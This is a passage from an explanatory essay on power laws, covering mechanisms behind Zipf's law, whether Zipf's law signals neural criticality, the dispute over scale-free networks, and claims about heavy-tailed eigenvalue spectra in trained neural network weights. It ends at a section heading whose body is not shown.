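In cumulative advantage, items that already have more gain more. Yule proposed it in the 1920s to explain why a few genera of plants contain so many species. In his model, each species is equally likely to split in two, so large genera gain species faster, and after every m new species, one more founds a new genus. The resulting exponent is 2 + 1/m. Flowering plants have about three species per genus, which makes m about 2 and the exponent 2.5, and Willis and Yule had measured 2.5 ± 0.1. Newman thinks this agreement is most likely a coincidence, because the model ignores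 extinction. Simon applied the idea to text in 1955. At each step the writer either introduces a new word, with probability ψ, or repeats an old one with a probability proportional to its past use. Ferrer i Cancho and Servedio give the exponent as 1 + 1/(1 − ψ), which is always above 2. *Moby Dick* has 17,190 distinct words among 218,522, or about one new word in 13, so the formula predicts 2.09, but the observed exponent is 1.95. The same process, called preferential attachment, has become a leading explanation for the structure of networks.

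Exponential growth that stops at a random time also produces power laws. Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, consider a quantity that grows as e^(μt) until a random time T, where the probability that T exceeds t is e^(−νt). The final size exceeds x if T exceeds (ln x)/μ, which has probability x^(−ν/μ), so the density's exponent is 1 + ν/μ. Two exponentials combine, as in random typing, with age in place of word length. Older towns are exponentially larger but exponentially rarer. If growth also fluctuates at random, the model predicts a second power law among the smallest values. Reed and Hughes found signs of one in the sizes of 19,399 American settlements and the incomes of 216 million Americans, but the evidence is weak because it consists of roughly straight lines on logarithmic plots.

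Mixing groups that do not follow a power law can also produce one. *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2016) shows that Zipf's law appears when a word picked at random from a text is about as likely to be rare as common, over many orders of magnitude of frequency. Mixing groups with different typical frequencies can create this spread. Conjunctions, for example, are few and common, while nouns are many and mostly rare. Words taken together follow Zipf's law even though most parts of speech do not follow it individually. The part of speech accounts for 58% of the variance in the logarithm of frequency, though Aitchison and colleagues can only speculate about why the parts of speech differ so much. In random typing, differences in word length create the spread. But a variable that could produce the law need not be its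 cause in a given case. Antibody sequences from zebrafish also vary in length and follow Zipf's law, yet length explained less than half the variance in 12 of 14 data sets, and the law held even among sequences of equal length.

### Does Zipf's law show that the brain is at a critical point?

Neuroscientists can record which cells in a group fire during each short time window and rank the firing patterns by frequency. In some recordings, including some from the retina, the frequencies follow Zipf's law. *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (Mora and Bialek, 2010) called the law "in a certain precise sense, a signature of criticality".

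Their argument uses two quantities from physics. The energy of a pattern is E = −ln P, where P is its probability, so rare patterns have high energy. The entropy S(E) is the logarithm of the number of patterns with energy near E. The probability of finding the system near energy E is proportional to e^(S(E) − E). In a large system this probability usually has a sharp peak, which means that nearly all observed patterns are about equally rare. Under Zipf's law, patterns become more numerous as fast as they become rarer, so S and E rise together and the peak flattens. Physicists associate such wide fluctuations in energy with critical points like those of fluids and magnets. Observations of Zipf's law therefore helped revive the idea that biological systems, including neural networks, operate near a phase transition, perhaps because evolution tuned them to it.

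However, neurons that do not interact can produce the same balance. Suppose ten neurons fire independently, each with probability p, and a changing stimulus makes p take every value between 0 and 1 equally often. Each pattern with exactly k active neurons then has an average probability of 1/(11 C(k)), where C(k) is the number of such patterns. Silence has probability 1/11, each of the 10 patterns with one active neuron has probability 1/110, and each of the 45 patterns with two has probability 1/495. As the number of patterns grows, the probability of each one falls by the same factor. If p stays at 0.5 instead, all 1,024 patterns are equally likely and do not follow Zipf's law.

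In *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013) proved a general version of this result for large systems. They also simulated 200 units that responded with different strengths to one fluctuating hidden variable. The slope of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes was −1.012, and −1.011 when they added random interactions between the units. The variable did not need precise tuning. With 100 identical units, the law appeared when the variable's standard deviation was 1 or 100, but not when it was 0.1.

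The firing patterns of a motion-sensitive neuron in a blowfly over 40 successive milliseconds closely follow Zipf's law. A simulated neuron given the same stimulus, with the same average firing rate and minimum gap between spikes, also produced the law, even though nothing in the simulation placed it at a critical point.

Aitchison and colleagues studied 30 cells from mouse retinas exposed to flashes of light. Most of the cells fired more just after a flash and less later, so the time since the flash acted as a hidden variable. The recordings were too short to plot how often each firing pattern occurred, so the researchers fitted a model to the data and drew a million patterns from it. The model assumed that the cells fire independently at any given time after a flash. Patterns pooled over all times followed Zipf's law, but patterns from any one short interval followed it less closely or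 not at all. This shows that shared timing is enough to produce the law, but not that interactions between the cells are absent or unimportant.

A shared stimulus does not always produce Zipf's law. If each neuron responds most strongly to a different position and the stimulus only moves between positions, different neurons fire but the overall level of activity stays the same, and the law does not appear.

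Conversely, a system can be critical without following Zipf's law in practice. *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023) examined a version of the Ising model in which every unit interacts with every other. Even at the critical temperature, the model's fluctuations were too small to produce an observable Zipf's law, although the law might appear among the rarest patterns. The brain may still be near some critical point, but Zipf's law alone is weak evidence of that.

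### Telling mechanisms apart

Stumpf and Porter argued in 2012 that a power law needs both statistical support and a mechanism, and that without a concrete theory, even a statistically sound power law is not evidence of universality. Their best example was the relation between body size and metabolism, which is supported by a theory and by data from bacteria to whales. They rated Zipf's law lower for its mechanism. The blog post *Save Zipf’s Law (new anti-credulous-power-law article)* objected that Simon's process explains the law well, but conceded that it is more of a statistical account than a deeper mechanistic one. Many mechanisms can produce the right curve for word frequencies, so matching the curve does not show which mechanism is responsible.

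In *The Future of Power Law Research*, Mitzenmacher (2005) divided the research into five stages: observing a power law, interpreting it, modelling it, validating the model and using it to control the system. He argued that most work stopped at modelling, and he wanted every paper that proposes a model to at least explain how to validate it.

He suggested following a system over time to check the model's assumptions directly. For cumulative advantage, researchers can measure whether papers with twice as many citations gain new ones twice as fast. Simon's model of text also assumes that new words arrive at a constant rate, so the second half of a novel should introduce as many new words as the first. In real texts the rate usually falls, which is evidence against the simplest version of the model even when the exponent is about right.

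Mechanisms also differ in what they predict beyond the distribution they were built to explain. Random typing, for example, predicts the wrong word lengths. Cumulative advantage that treats all words alike should produce a power law among nouns considered separately, but Aitchison and colleagues found none. Reed and Hughes tested another such prediction when they looked for a second power law among small towns and low incomes.

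The most direct test is to change the supposed cause. Schwab and colleagues proposed varying how widely a stimulus fluctuates while recording the neurons that respond to it. As the fluctuations shrink, Zipf's law should fade if the stimulus is the hidden variable behind it, but persist if interactions between neurons hold the network at a critical point regardless of the stimulus.

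## The dispute over scale-free networks

Cumulative advantage, one of the processes that can produce Zipf's law, is also the basis of a universality claim about networks. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that the number of links per node follows a power law in several unrelated networks, "independent of the system and the identity of its constituents". Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, quotes the sentence and calls the paper one of the most influential and most controversial in the field. According to Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018), Barabási's 2002 book *Linked* extended the claim to most complex networks and said the exponent usually lies between 2 and 3. He was therefore claiming both a shared functional form and a narrow range of exponents.

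A node's degree is its number of links, and the degree distribution gives the share of nodes with each degree. In a random network, every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, so degrees cluster around the average. If 5,000 nodes have six links each on average, even the best-connected node usually has fewer than 20. If degrees follow a power law instead, a few nodes, called hubs, can have hundreds of links. Such networks are called "scale-free" because they have no typical degree. With an exponent of 3, nodes with 20 links are 3.4 times as common as nodes with 30, and the same ratio holds between nodes with 200 links and nodes with 300.

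### The Barabási–Albert model

Barabási and Albert attributed the power law to growth and preferential attachment, the network form of cumulative advantage. In the simplest version, nodes join one at a time, and each links to one existing node with probability proportional to that node's degree.

Each link has two ends, so after t steps the degrees add up to about 2t, and a node of degree k receives the next link with probability k/(2t). Let p(k) be the share of nodes with degree k once the shares have settled. The group with degree k gains a member when a node of degree k − 1 receives a link and loses one when a node of degree k does, so for k of 2 or more

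p(k) = ((k − 1)/2) p(k − 1) − (k/2) p(k).

New nodes start with degree 1, which gives p(1) = 1 − p(1)/2, or 2/3. Working upwards from there leads to

p(k) = 4/(k(k + 1)(k + 2)).

For large k this is close to 4/k³, a power law with exponent 3, but not at low degrees. The share falls by a factor of 4 between degrees 1 and 2 and by a factor of 7 between degrees 10 and 20, while a pure power law with exponent 3 would fall by a factor of 8 in both cases. The standard model of a scale-free network therefore does not have an exact power-law distribution, which became important in the dispute.

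### Why the claim mattered

Barabási's team argued that scale-free networks withstand the random failure of most nodes but are vulnerable to attacks on their hubs. Hubs also help epidemics spread, because an infection easily reaches a hub through its many links and then passes to many other nodes. The spread therefore depends on the average squared degree. If the exponent lies between 2 and 3, the average degree stays finite as the network grows, but the average squared degree increases without limit.

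In many models, a disease dies out if its transmission rate is below some threshold. A well-known result from 2001 is that infinite scale-free networks with exponents below 3 have no such threshold, so even a weakly contagious disease can reach a large part of the population. If most real networks were scale-free, this result would matter a great deal for public health.

The early evidence was mostly visual. In *me and power laws*, Holme (2018) recalls that he and his colleagues plotted degrees on logarithmic axes and squinted at the screen from the side to judge whether the line was straight. They excused bends at low degrees because only the tail counted, and bends at high degrees because the network was finite.

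### Broido and Clauset's test

Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested the claim on 928 data sets in *Scale-free networks are rare*, published in 2019. About half of the networks were biological, and the rest were social, technological, transport or information networks. They ranged in size from hundreds to millions of nodes. A January 2018 preprint used 927 data sets and reported somewhat different figures.

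Many networks have more than one degree distribution. A web page, for example, has both incoming and outgoing links. Broido and Clauset therefore converted each data set into simple graphs, whose links have no direction or weight. The 2018 preprint describes the rules:

- A directed network gives three lists of degrees, for incoming links, outgoing links and the total.
- A network that changes over time gives one graph per snapshot and one for all snapshots combined. A directed network with ten snapshots therefore produces 33 lists.
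- A network with two kinds of node, such as directors and company boards, gives three graphs: the original, one that connects directors who share a board, and one that connects boards that share a director.

They discarded graphs with an average degree below 2 or above the square root of the number of nodes, since such graphs could hardly be scale-free. This removed about 80% of the 18,448 graphs and left 3,662. Most of the discarded graphs came from a few data sets, and the results count each data set once, no matter how many graphs it produced.

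They applied the recipe of Clauset and colleagues to each graph and compared the power law with four rivals: the exponential, the log-normal, the power law with a cut-off, and the Weibull distribution, whose tail can be thin or heavy. Each data set could then fall into one or more of these categories:

| Category | Requirement | Published | Preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No rival fits clearly better in at least 50% of graphs | 46% | 52% |
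| Weakest | The test does not reject the power law in at least 50% of graphs | 29% | 33% |
| Weak | Weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% | 24% |
| Strong | Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 in at least 50% of graphs | 10% | 11% |
| Strongest | Strong in at least 90% of graphs, and no rival clearly better in at least 95% | 4% | 4% |
| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% | 43% |

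A network can be Super-Weak even if the test rejects the power law, as long as no alternative distribution fits better. The preprint's abstract reports that 52% of networks show the "weakest-possible evidence", which means Super-Weak, not the category named Weakest.

The log-normal fitted better than the power law in 48% of data sets and worse in 12%. Even the exponential, which has a thin tail, won more often (41%) than it lost (33%). The results also varied by domain:

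| Domain | Not Scale Free | Super-Weak | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 63% | 33% | 19% | 6% |
| Social | 50% | 41% | 48% | 0% |
| Technological | 8% | 90% | 42% | 1% |

The biological networks in the Strongest category were mainly metabolic. Among technological networks, 28% reached Strong, including about half of the maps of the Internet, but no social network did. The share of social networks without any evidence of scale-free structure rose from 19% in the preprint to 50% in the later version. Almost all road and airport networks failed.

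These percentages depend on which networks researchers happened to collect. Networks of fungi and slime moulds, which grow in physical space and were never likely to be scale-free, made up 28% of the corpus, and all of them failed. Without them, the Weakest category rises from 29% to 40%, but the Strongest rises only from 4% to 5%.

### Validation on artificial networks

Broido and Clauset also tried their procedure on artificial networks of 5,000 nodes, 100 of each type. In vertex copying, which also produces a power law, a new node copies many of its links from an existing node. The preprint gives these results:

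| Type of network | Super-Weak | Weakest | Strong | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential attachment | 87% | 62% | 60% | 0% |
| Vertex copying | 88% | 74% | 70% | 0% |
| Random | 16% | 51% | 0% | 0% |

The Strong category separates the random networks from the others, but the Weakest category does not. Half of the random networks met the requirement for Weakest, compared with 29% of the real ones, so meeting it is poor evidence of a power law. None of the artificial networks could reach Strongest. In the two scale-free types, every node had exactly three outgoing links, so one of the three lists of degrees was constant and always failed.

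### Barabási's reply

In March 2018 Barabási answered the preprint with a commentary called *Love is All You Need*. He pointed out that 38% of the preferential-attachment networks had failed to qualify even for the Weakest category, and questioned the value of a test that could not identify the model that defines the subject. He blamed the rule that gives equal weight to each graph derived from a network. In a citation network, the number of citations that papers receive follows a power law, but journal policies limit how many papers each one cites. The title comes from a parody in which an algorithm splits the word "Love" into 14 fragments, finds that only one matches, and concludes that the word does not contain love.

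He was right about the voting rule, but changing it makes a limited difference. The published paper includes a check that accepts a data set if any of its lists of degrees meets the requirements. Under that check, Strong and Strongest become the same category, which contains 18% of the data sets.

The rule also doesn't explain all the failures on artificial networks. The test rejected a power law for 20% of the lists of incoming links, twice the intended error rate. In *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence*, van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues (2020) simulated preferential attachment with an exponent of 2.1. Below about 10,000 nodes, the recipe often estimated the exponent wrongly and then rejected the power law. They estimate that about 70% of Broido and Clauset's networks are smaller than this. Nobody knows how many of the rejections on real networks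 are mistakes, but a rejection in a small network is weaker evidence than it appears.

Barabási mainly objected that nobody should expect a pure power law. Real networks lose nodes, for example, and gain links between old ones, and each process changes the degree distribution in a predictable way. If existing nodes link to one another, the distribution becomes proportional to (k + A)^(−γ), where k is the degree, A is a constant and γ is the exponent, and the curve flattens at low degrees. If a node's chance of gaining links grows more slowly than its degree, the result is a stretched exponential or a power law with a cut-off. He compared the test to dropping a rock and a feather and concluding from their different speeds that the theory of gravity is wrong. In the preprint, 51% of data sets favoured a power law with a cut-off, which he took as confirmation of the theory. The figure was 56%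 in the published version.

A cut-off is weak confirmation, because a finite network can have one whatever process built it. Cut-offs also don't explain why so few networks passed the tests. When Broido and Clauset stopped counting a power law with a cut-off as a rival model, the Strong category grew only from 10.6% to 11.4% of the preprint's data sets. Clauset told Quanta Magazine that watching 1,000 objects fall would reveal both gravity and air resistance, but that no comparable pattern had appeared in nearly 1,000 networks.

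Barabási argues for a shared mechanism instead of a shared distribution. He writes that the mechanism's exponents vary from 2 to 8 in real networks, which gives up the narrow range in *Linked*. A degree distribution cannot show that this mechanism produced a network. Like Mitzenmacher, Barabási recommends checking the mechanism directly, and he suggests using records of when each link appeared. Broido and Clauset accept that such a mechanism operates in citation networks.

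He also argues that a high average squared degree is enough to produce most of the interesting consequences, even without a pure power law. This preserves much of the theory's usefulness, but it is a weaker claim because many heavy-tailed distributions meet the condition. The network scientist Duncan Watts called a similar retreat to heavy tails "shifting the goal posts". Broido and Clauset also tested whether the average squared degree increases with network size as fast as the scale-free hypothesis predicts, and found little evidence that it does.

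### Infinite networks

Other defenders hold that "scale-free" has an exact meaning only for infinite networks. As Holme describes this view, a network is scale-free if its degree distribution would approach a power law as the network kept growing in the same way. A network could therefore fail a power-law test at its current size and still be scale-free.

But a successful test doesn't settle the question either. *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of preferential attachment in which the chance of a new link is proportional to k^1.15 instead of k. With an average degree of 4, the distribution looks like a power law until the network has about 10^17 nodes, but it is not one in the limit. To apply the definition, researchers would have to work out how a network grew and extrapolate to infinity, which Holme considers strictly impossible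 when nobody recorded the growth. The definition protects the original claim from contrary evidence, but it also rules out most of the evidence for the claim, because that evidence came from finite networks.

### A broader definition

Voitalov and colleagues proposed a definition that allows for impurities. They call a distribution a power law if the share of nodes with degree above k equals

ℓ(k) k^(−(α − 1)),

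where ℓ(tk)/ℓ(k) approaches 1 for any fixed t as k grows. The function ℓ may be a logarithm, for example, which rises by only 5% when k goes from one million to two million. The definition restricts only the far tail, so low degrees can have any distribution at all. The Barabási–Albert model qualifies.

Voitalov et al. (2019) applied three estimators of the exponent to 115 networks with at least 1,000 nodes. They counted a list of degrees as a power law if all three estimates were below 5, a limit they call arbitrary. Of the undirected networks, 49% qualified. Of the directed networks, 24% qualified for both incoming and outgoing links, and 82% qualified for at least one. They concluded that scale-free networks are "definitely not" rare.

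That is fair under their definition, but the claim is much weaker. The result about epidemics requires an exponent below 3, and only 29% of the undirected networks met that condition. Voitalov and colleagues also explain that no statistical test can decide whether finite data come from a distribution that fits the definition. Suppose that, on average, one node in 5,000 follows a power law and the rest follow a uniform distribution. The combined distribution fits the definition, but a network of 1,000 nodes would probably contain no nodes from the power-law part.

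### Correcting for finite size

Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, kept the power law and asked whether the limited size of real networks explains the deviations. They used finite-size scaling, a method from the study of phase transitions. If a network of N nodes follows a power law up to a cut-off that grows with N, the share of nodes with degree k or more should be

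P(k, N) = k^(−γ) f(k N^d),

where γ is now one less than the exponent of the degree distribution, d is negative, and f is the same function for every size. Most real networks come in only one size, so Serafino and colleagues made smaller versions. They picked a quarter, a half and three quarters of the nodes at random, 100 times each, and kept only the links between the chosen nodes. If the network is scale-free, plotting P k^γ against k N^d should put the curves for all four sizes on top of one another.

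They added a second test, based on how the averages of powers of the degree grow with network size, and classified 27% of 185 networks as strongly scale-free, 23% as weakly scale-free and 50% as not scale-free. Of the biological networks, 70% were strongly or weakly scale-free, compared with 31% of social networks and 17% of infrastructure networks. They had removed near-copies from the data, including more than 100 networks of Norwegian company boards. The method also classified 98% of 1,000 simulated Barabási–Albert networks as strongly scale-free, though these had 10,000 nodes, twice as many as Broido and Clauset's.

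Of all the replies, this one comes closest to a successful defense of the original claim, because it uses a test for an actual power law that a network can fail. However, log-normal distributions with a large enough spread also pass, and the sizes compared differ only by a factor of four. Even at face value, the results support power laws in about half of the networks, which makes power laws common but not universal.

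### Sampled networks

Many data sets cover only part of a network. Stumpf, Wiuf and May showed in 2005 that a randomly sampled part of a scale-free network is not itself scale-free. Serafino and colleagues explain that the sample deviates from a power law among nodes with few connections.

If we keep a random half of the nodes in a Barabási–Albert network, for example, each remaining node keeps each of its links with probability 1/2. By the formula for p(k), about 39% of the remaining nodes then have no links, 45% have one and 9% have two. Nodes with one link are now 5 times as common as nodes with two, up from 4 times in the full network. But a hub with 1,000 links keeps about 500, and the exponent of the tail is still 3. For this reason, Serafino and colleagues compared their smaller networks only above a minimum degree.

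Sampling can also create a power law. Early maps of the Internet relied on traceroute, which records the paths data takes from one machine to another. *Mathematical and Algorithmic Analysis of Network and Biological Data* (2014) notes that such maps may show a power law even if every node in the real network has the same number of links. The presence or absence of a power law in a sampled network is therefore uncertain evidence about the whole network.

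### One term for two things

Holme argues that the two sides used one term for two things. One camp thinks of scale-free networks as ideal objects in the limit of infinite size, and the other as real, finite networks whose degrees follow a power law. In *Steak-pun networks* (2018), he had described one camp as seeing scale-freeness as an emergent property and the other as seeing it as a statistical one. In 2019 he suggested that researchers could keep both ideas and distinguish "emergent" from "statistical" scale-free networks. *Scale-Free Networks beyond Power-Law Degree Distribution* (2023) still described universality as a matter of debate.

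The distinction affects what a successful test implies. For example, the result about epidemic thresholds holds only for infinite networks, so it applies only approximately to a finite network that passes Broido and Clauset's test with an exponent of 2. Holme, however, thinks that most conclusions about how networks function would have survived if researchers had claimed only that degree distributions look roughly straight on logarithmic plots. He expects that if the field started again with today's data and mathematics, heavy-tailed degree distributions would still be central, but nobody would believe that real networks typically follow power laws.

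## Power laws in the weights of trained networks

Some claims about neural networks resemble the claim about scale-free networks. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) reported that certain numbers computed from the weights of large, well-trained networks follow power laws. Their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization, also links the exponent to how well a network performs. The fitted exponent could track performance even if the numbers do not follow a power law, so this link needs different evidence from the claim that the power laws are universal.

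### Eigenvalues of a weight matrix

The weights between two layers form a matrix W, with N rows and M columns. Multiplying a list of activations by W scales its length by a factor that depends on its direction. The eigenvalues of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W, are the squares of these factors along M perpendicular directions. For example, if W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), then WᵀW has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and its eigenvalues are 9 and 1. W makes the vector (1, 1) three times longer and leaves the length of (1, −1) unchanged.

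An untrained network provides a null model, because its weights are independent random numbers. If they have mean zero and variance σ², and N is at least M, the eigenvalues of a large matrix WᵀW/N follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. With Q = N/M, its density is

p(λ) = Q √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²λ),

between the edges λ₋ = σ²(1 − 1/√Q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + 1/√Q)², and zero elsewhere. The distribution therefore has no tail. For a matrix of 2,450 by 500, the upper edge is only seven times the lower one.

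Martin and Mahoney trained LeNet5, a 1998 design for recognising handwritten digits, and examined a layer of this size in it. Most of the layer's 500 eigenvalues still fitted a Marchenko–Pastur curve, which ended near 3.5, but a few lay well beyond it, the largest close to 25. In AlexNet, a much larger image classifier from 2012, no Marchenko–Pastur curve fitted the eigenvalues of one layer well, but a power law with an exponent of about 2.25 did.

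### The theory and its claim of universality

Martin and Mahoney interpret the heavy tail as a sign that training by itself regularizes the network, meaning that it keeps the network from fitting the noise in its training data. They describe five phases, from a random-looking spectrum (the set of eigenvalues) through a few outliers to a heavy tail, plus a degenerate sixth phase in which many eigenvalues drop to zero. They produced the first five in one small network by reducing the number of examples per weight update from 500 to 2. Test accuracy generally rose as that number fell.

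The idea of universality comes from random matrix theory. If the elements of a very large matrix are independent draws from a power law with density proportional to x^(−1−μ), and μ is below 4, the eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent

α = 1 + μ/2.

Random matrices with independent, heavy-tailed elements fall into classes according to the tail exponent μ, whatever the exact distribution of the elements. But trained weights are not independent, and their individual values are not heavy-tailed, so Martin and Mahoney use these matrices only as stand-ins for strongly correlated weights. In *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), they add that they cannot say which mechanism, if any, is at work. The analogy therefore lacks a reason, such as the renormalisation group provides in physics, why these particular systems should belong to one class.

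The same paper reports fits to nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 architectures. Between 70% and 80% of the exponents lay between 2 and 4, and another 10–20% lay below 2. Martin and Mahoney called this "a remarkable Universality", though they noted that exponents could reach 10 or more. The range from 2 to 4 is wide, because a tail with an exponent of 4 falls much faster than one with an exponent of 2. These results support at most a shared functional form, and even that needs separate evidence, because the fitting formula returns an exponent even for data that don't follow a power law.

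### Choosing the tail and measuring the exponent

Martin and Mahoney used Clauset and colleagues' method, which picks the start of the tail by minimising the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Others fix the tail in advance. For example, *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (Loftus, 2026) used the largest tenth of the eigenvalues. Varying this share between 30% and 5% gave exponents from 1.47 to 1.87 for a typical trained network.

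He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, found a similar effect in three small transformers trained to translate English into Chinese. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. They followed one weight matrix through training. Most exponents lay between 2 and 4 when they estimated the tail's starting point separately for each fit, but between 1.8 and 2.6 when they fixed it at 0.1. Part of the apparent agreement between networks can therefore come from how the analyst defines the tail.

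The estimated exponents are also imprecise. In a layer with 512 eigenvalues, a fit to the largest tenth uses about 50 of them. For an estimated exponent of 3, the nominal standard error is (3 − 1)/√50, or 0.28, and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 3.6. This covers more than half of the range from 2 to 4.

Even this standard error is only nominal, because the formula assumes independent values. Eigenvalues of random matrices repel one another, so they are more evenly spaced than independent draws. Loftus measured this by dividing the smaller of each pair of neighbouring gaps by the larger. This ratio averages about 0.39 for independent values, but it averaged 0.53 in his networks, both before and after training. Evenly spaced values tend to follow a smooth curve more closely than independent draws do, so the standard error may be too large and the goodness-of-fit test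 too lenient. In the earthquake data, by contrast, dependence made the test too strict. Training the same network from several seeds would show directly how much the exponent varies.

### Comparisons with other distributions

In their first study, Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with a log-normal, an exponential, a stretched exponential and a truncated power law, which has an exponential cut-off. They reported that either the pure or the truncated power law fitted best in every case. The truncated version was the best fit more often when the exponent was small, so some of the heaviest tails were not pure power laws.

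The power law had less support in the 2025 transformer study, where He and colleagues compared it with the log-normal and the exponential and often found that the log-normal fitted better. They omitted the detailed results, and kept the power law because earlier work had supported it. They did not compare it with a truncated power law.

They then compared the power law with the exponential, which is much easier to beat. In their summary, they list three matrices per network for which the power law fitted significantly better than the exponential, but the first network alone has 27 matrices of the kind they examined. A better fit than the exponential is evidence of a heavy tail, but many distributions other than power laws also have heavy tails.

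He and colleagues also applied a goodness-of-fit rule to the matrix they followed through training. They call a spectrum heavy-tailed if its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the fitted power law is at most 2/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. For n = 100 the limit is 0.20, but only about one in twenty samples of 100 independent values from a true continuous power law lies more than 0.11 from its fitted curve. The rule therefore accepts spectra that a standard test would reject.

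These networks were small, so the result does not overturn the findings on large image classifiers. But supporters of the theory have moved away from the pure power law. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney acknowledge in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) that log-normal and truncated tails can be impossible to distinguish from power laws in practice, and their own model predicts a truncated power law for trained weights. There is fairly good evidence that the weights of large networks have heavy tails, but only weak evidence that those tails follow a pure power law.

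### Bias from the shape of the matrix

The Marchenko–Pastur edges depend on Q, so the shape of a matrix affects its spectrum even before training. With σ = 1, the eigenvalues of a square matrix range from 0 to 4, while those of a 512 × 100 matrix range from 0.31 to 2.08. Fitting a power law to the narrower spectrum gives a larger exponent.

Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, demonstrated the problem on two image classifiers with random weights, ResNet-34 and VGG-19. The usual method gave some layers much larger exponents than others, although none had been trained. When Hu and colleagues widened the networks, the final layer's matrix became more elongated and its exponent rose. The theoretical spectra of these random matrices have no power-law tail.

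The correction slides a fixed-shape window across each matrix, computes the eigenvalues of the submatrix at each position, pools them and fits one exponent. Convolutional layers, which apply small filters across an image, need an extra averaging step. After this correction, the untrained layers had nearly equal exponents.

The correction also improved a method that uses the exponents to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of a language model. With 80% of the weights of LLaMA-7B removed, the correction lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, from 96.0 to 79.4. But the result depended on the size and number of the windows, and fifteen windows of 500 by 500 gave 99.2, slightly worse than no correction.

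This bias matters for the universality claim because a histogram of exponents from thousands of matrices mixes the effects of training with those of matrix shape. Similarities or differences between two architectures' exponents could come from the proportions of their layers rather than from training.

### What could produce the tail

A network could inherit a power law from correlations in its training data. Hodgkinson and colleagues show that if the data were the only source of the heavy tail, the network's features would have the same exponent as the data. Different architectures trained on the same data would then share an exponent, but their paper cites studies in which the exponents differ. This counts against the data as the only cause, and also against a universal exponent. Matrix shape might explain some of the differences, though, so comparing exponents corrected for shape would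 be fairer.

Random fluctuations during training can also create power laws, because each update multiplies the current weights by a random factor as well as adding to them. In the form studied so far, this process gives individual weights heavy tails, which Martin and Mahoney did not observe.

A simpler possible explanation is a few large gradient steps. Each training step subtracts from W a multiple of the gradient, the direction of change that increases the error fastest. If the gradient is concentrated in a few directions, a large step can push a few eigenvalues beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge. According to Loftus, a change along one direction produces an outlier only if its strength exceeds σ²/√Q. Several outliers of different sizes could resemble a heavy tail in a fit to 50 eigenvalues, although this alone does not explain why they would follow a power law.

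Hodgkinson and colleagues propose a fourth mechanism, based on the repulsion between eigenvalues. In their model, the probability of a set of N eigenvalues contains the factor

|λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N)

for every pair, which makes nearly equal eigenvalues unlikely. When κ is very large, the model gives the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, and as κ falls the tail becomes heavier. They argue that κ is small when the eigenvectors, the directions that belong to the eigenvalues, have a rigid structure. For a matrix made of 100 by 100 blocks, each of size 10 by 10, κ is 1,000 if the matrix has no structure. It is about 10 if the eigenvectors are built from two smaller sets, and 0 if the matrix is diagonal.

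The model reproduces spectra from different phases of training, with values of κ from infinity down to 0.001. Since κ varies from spectrum to spectrum, this shows that the model is flexible enough to fit them, but not that rigid structure caused their tails. Measuring the eigenvectors' structure independently could test that explanation. Hodgkinson and colleagues consider it premature to link κ precisely to how well a network performs on new data.

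### Does the exponent predict quality?

Martin and Mahoney's software package, WeightWatcher, estimates the quality of a network from its weights alone. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026), the theory treats exponents between 2 and 4 as healthy, smaller ones as a sign of overfitting, and larger ones as a sign of too little training. Under this reading, a layer outside the range counts as badly trained, not as a counterexample to universality. The claim that exponents indicate quality is also in tension with the stronger universality claim, because an exponent that was the same in every network could not be used to distinguish good networks from bad ones.

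In their test on published image classifiers, Martin and Mahoney did not use the plain average of the exponents. They weighted each layer's exponent by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue:

α̂ = (1/L) Σ αₗ log₁₀ λₗ,max,

where L is the number of layers. Across eight versions of the VGG classifier, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.3% as α̂ fell from 1.84 to 0.81. A simple norm, based on the sum of the squared weights in each layer, followed the same trend with two outliers. Across 15 ResNets, α̂ did as well as the norm or slightly better.

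They count three of the other eleven families of networks as exceptions. In one of them, FDMobileNet, α̂ rose from 6.40 to 7.10 as accuracy improved from 44% to 65%. They count SqueezeNet as a success, but in their figures the slightly more accurate of its two models also has the larger α̂. Several families contain only two or three models, too few to establish a trend.

It is also hard to tell how much the exponent contributes to α̂. Martin and Mahoney derive an approximate equality between α log λmax and the logarithm of the sum of squared weights. To the extent that this holds, α̂ is another way of computing the norm. When a layer's largest eigenvalue is below 1, as happens in many ResNets, its logarithm is negative, so a larger exponent lowers α̂, even though the theory associates larger exponents with worse networks.

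He and colleagues used their goodness-of-fit rule to decide when to stop training. They chose the point at which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was furthest below its limit, and argued that the network generalises best there. Stopping at that point saved computing time, but the error on held-out data fell by a further 1.4% to 3.9% afterwards, so the rule selected a network slightly worse than the best one.

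### Controlled tests

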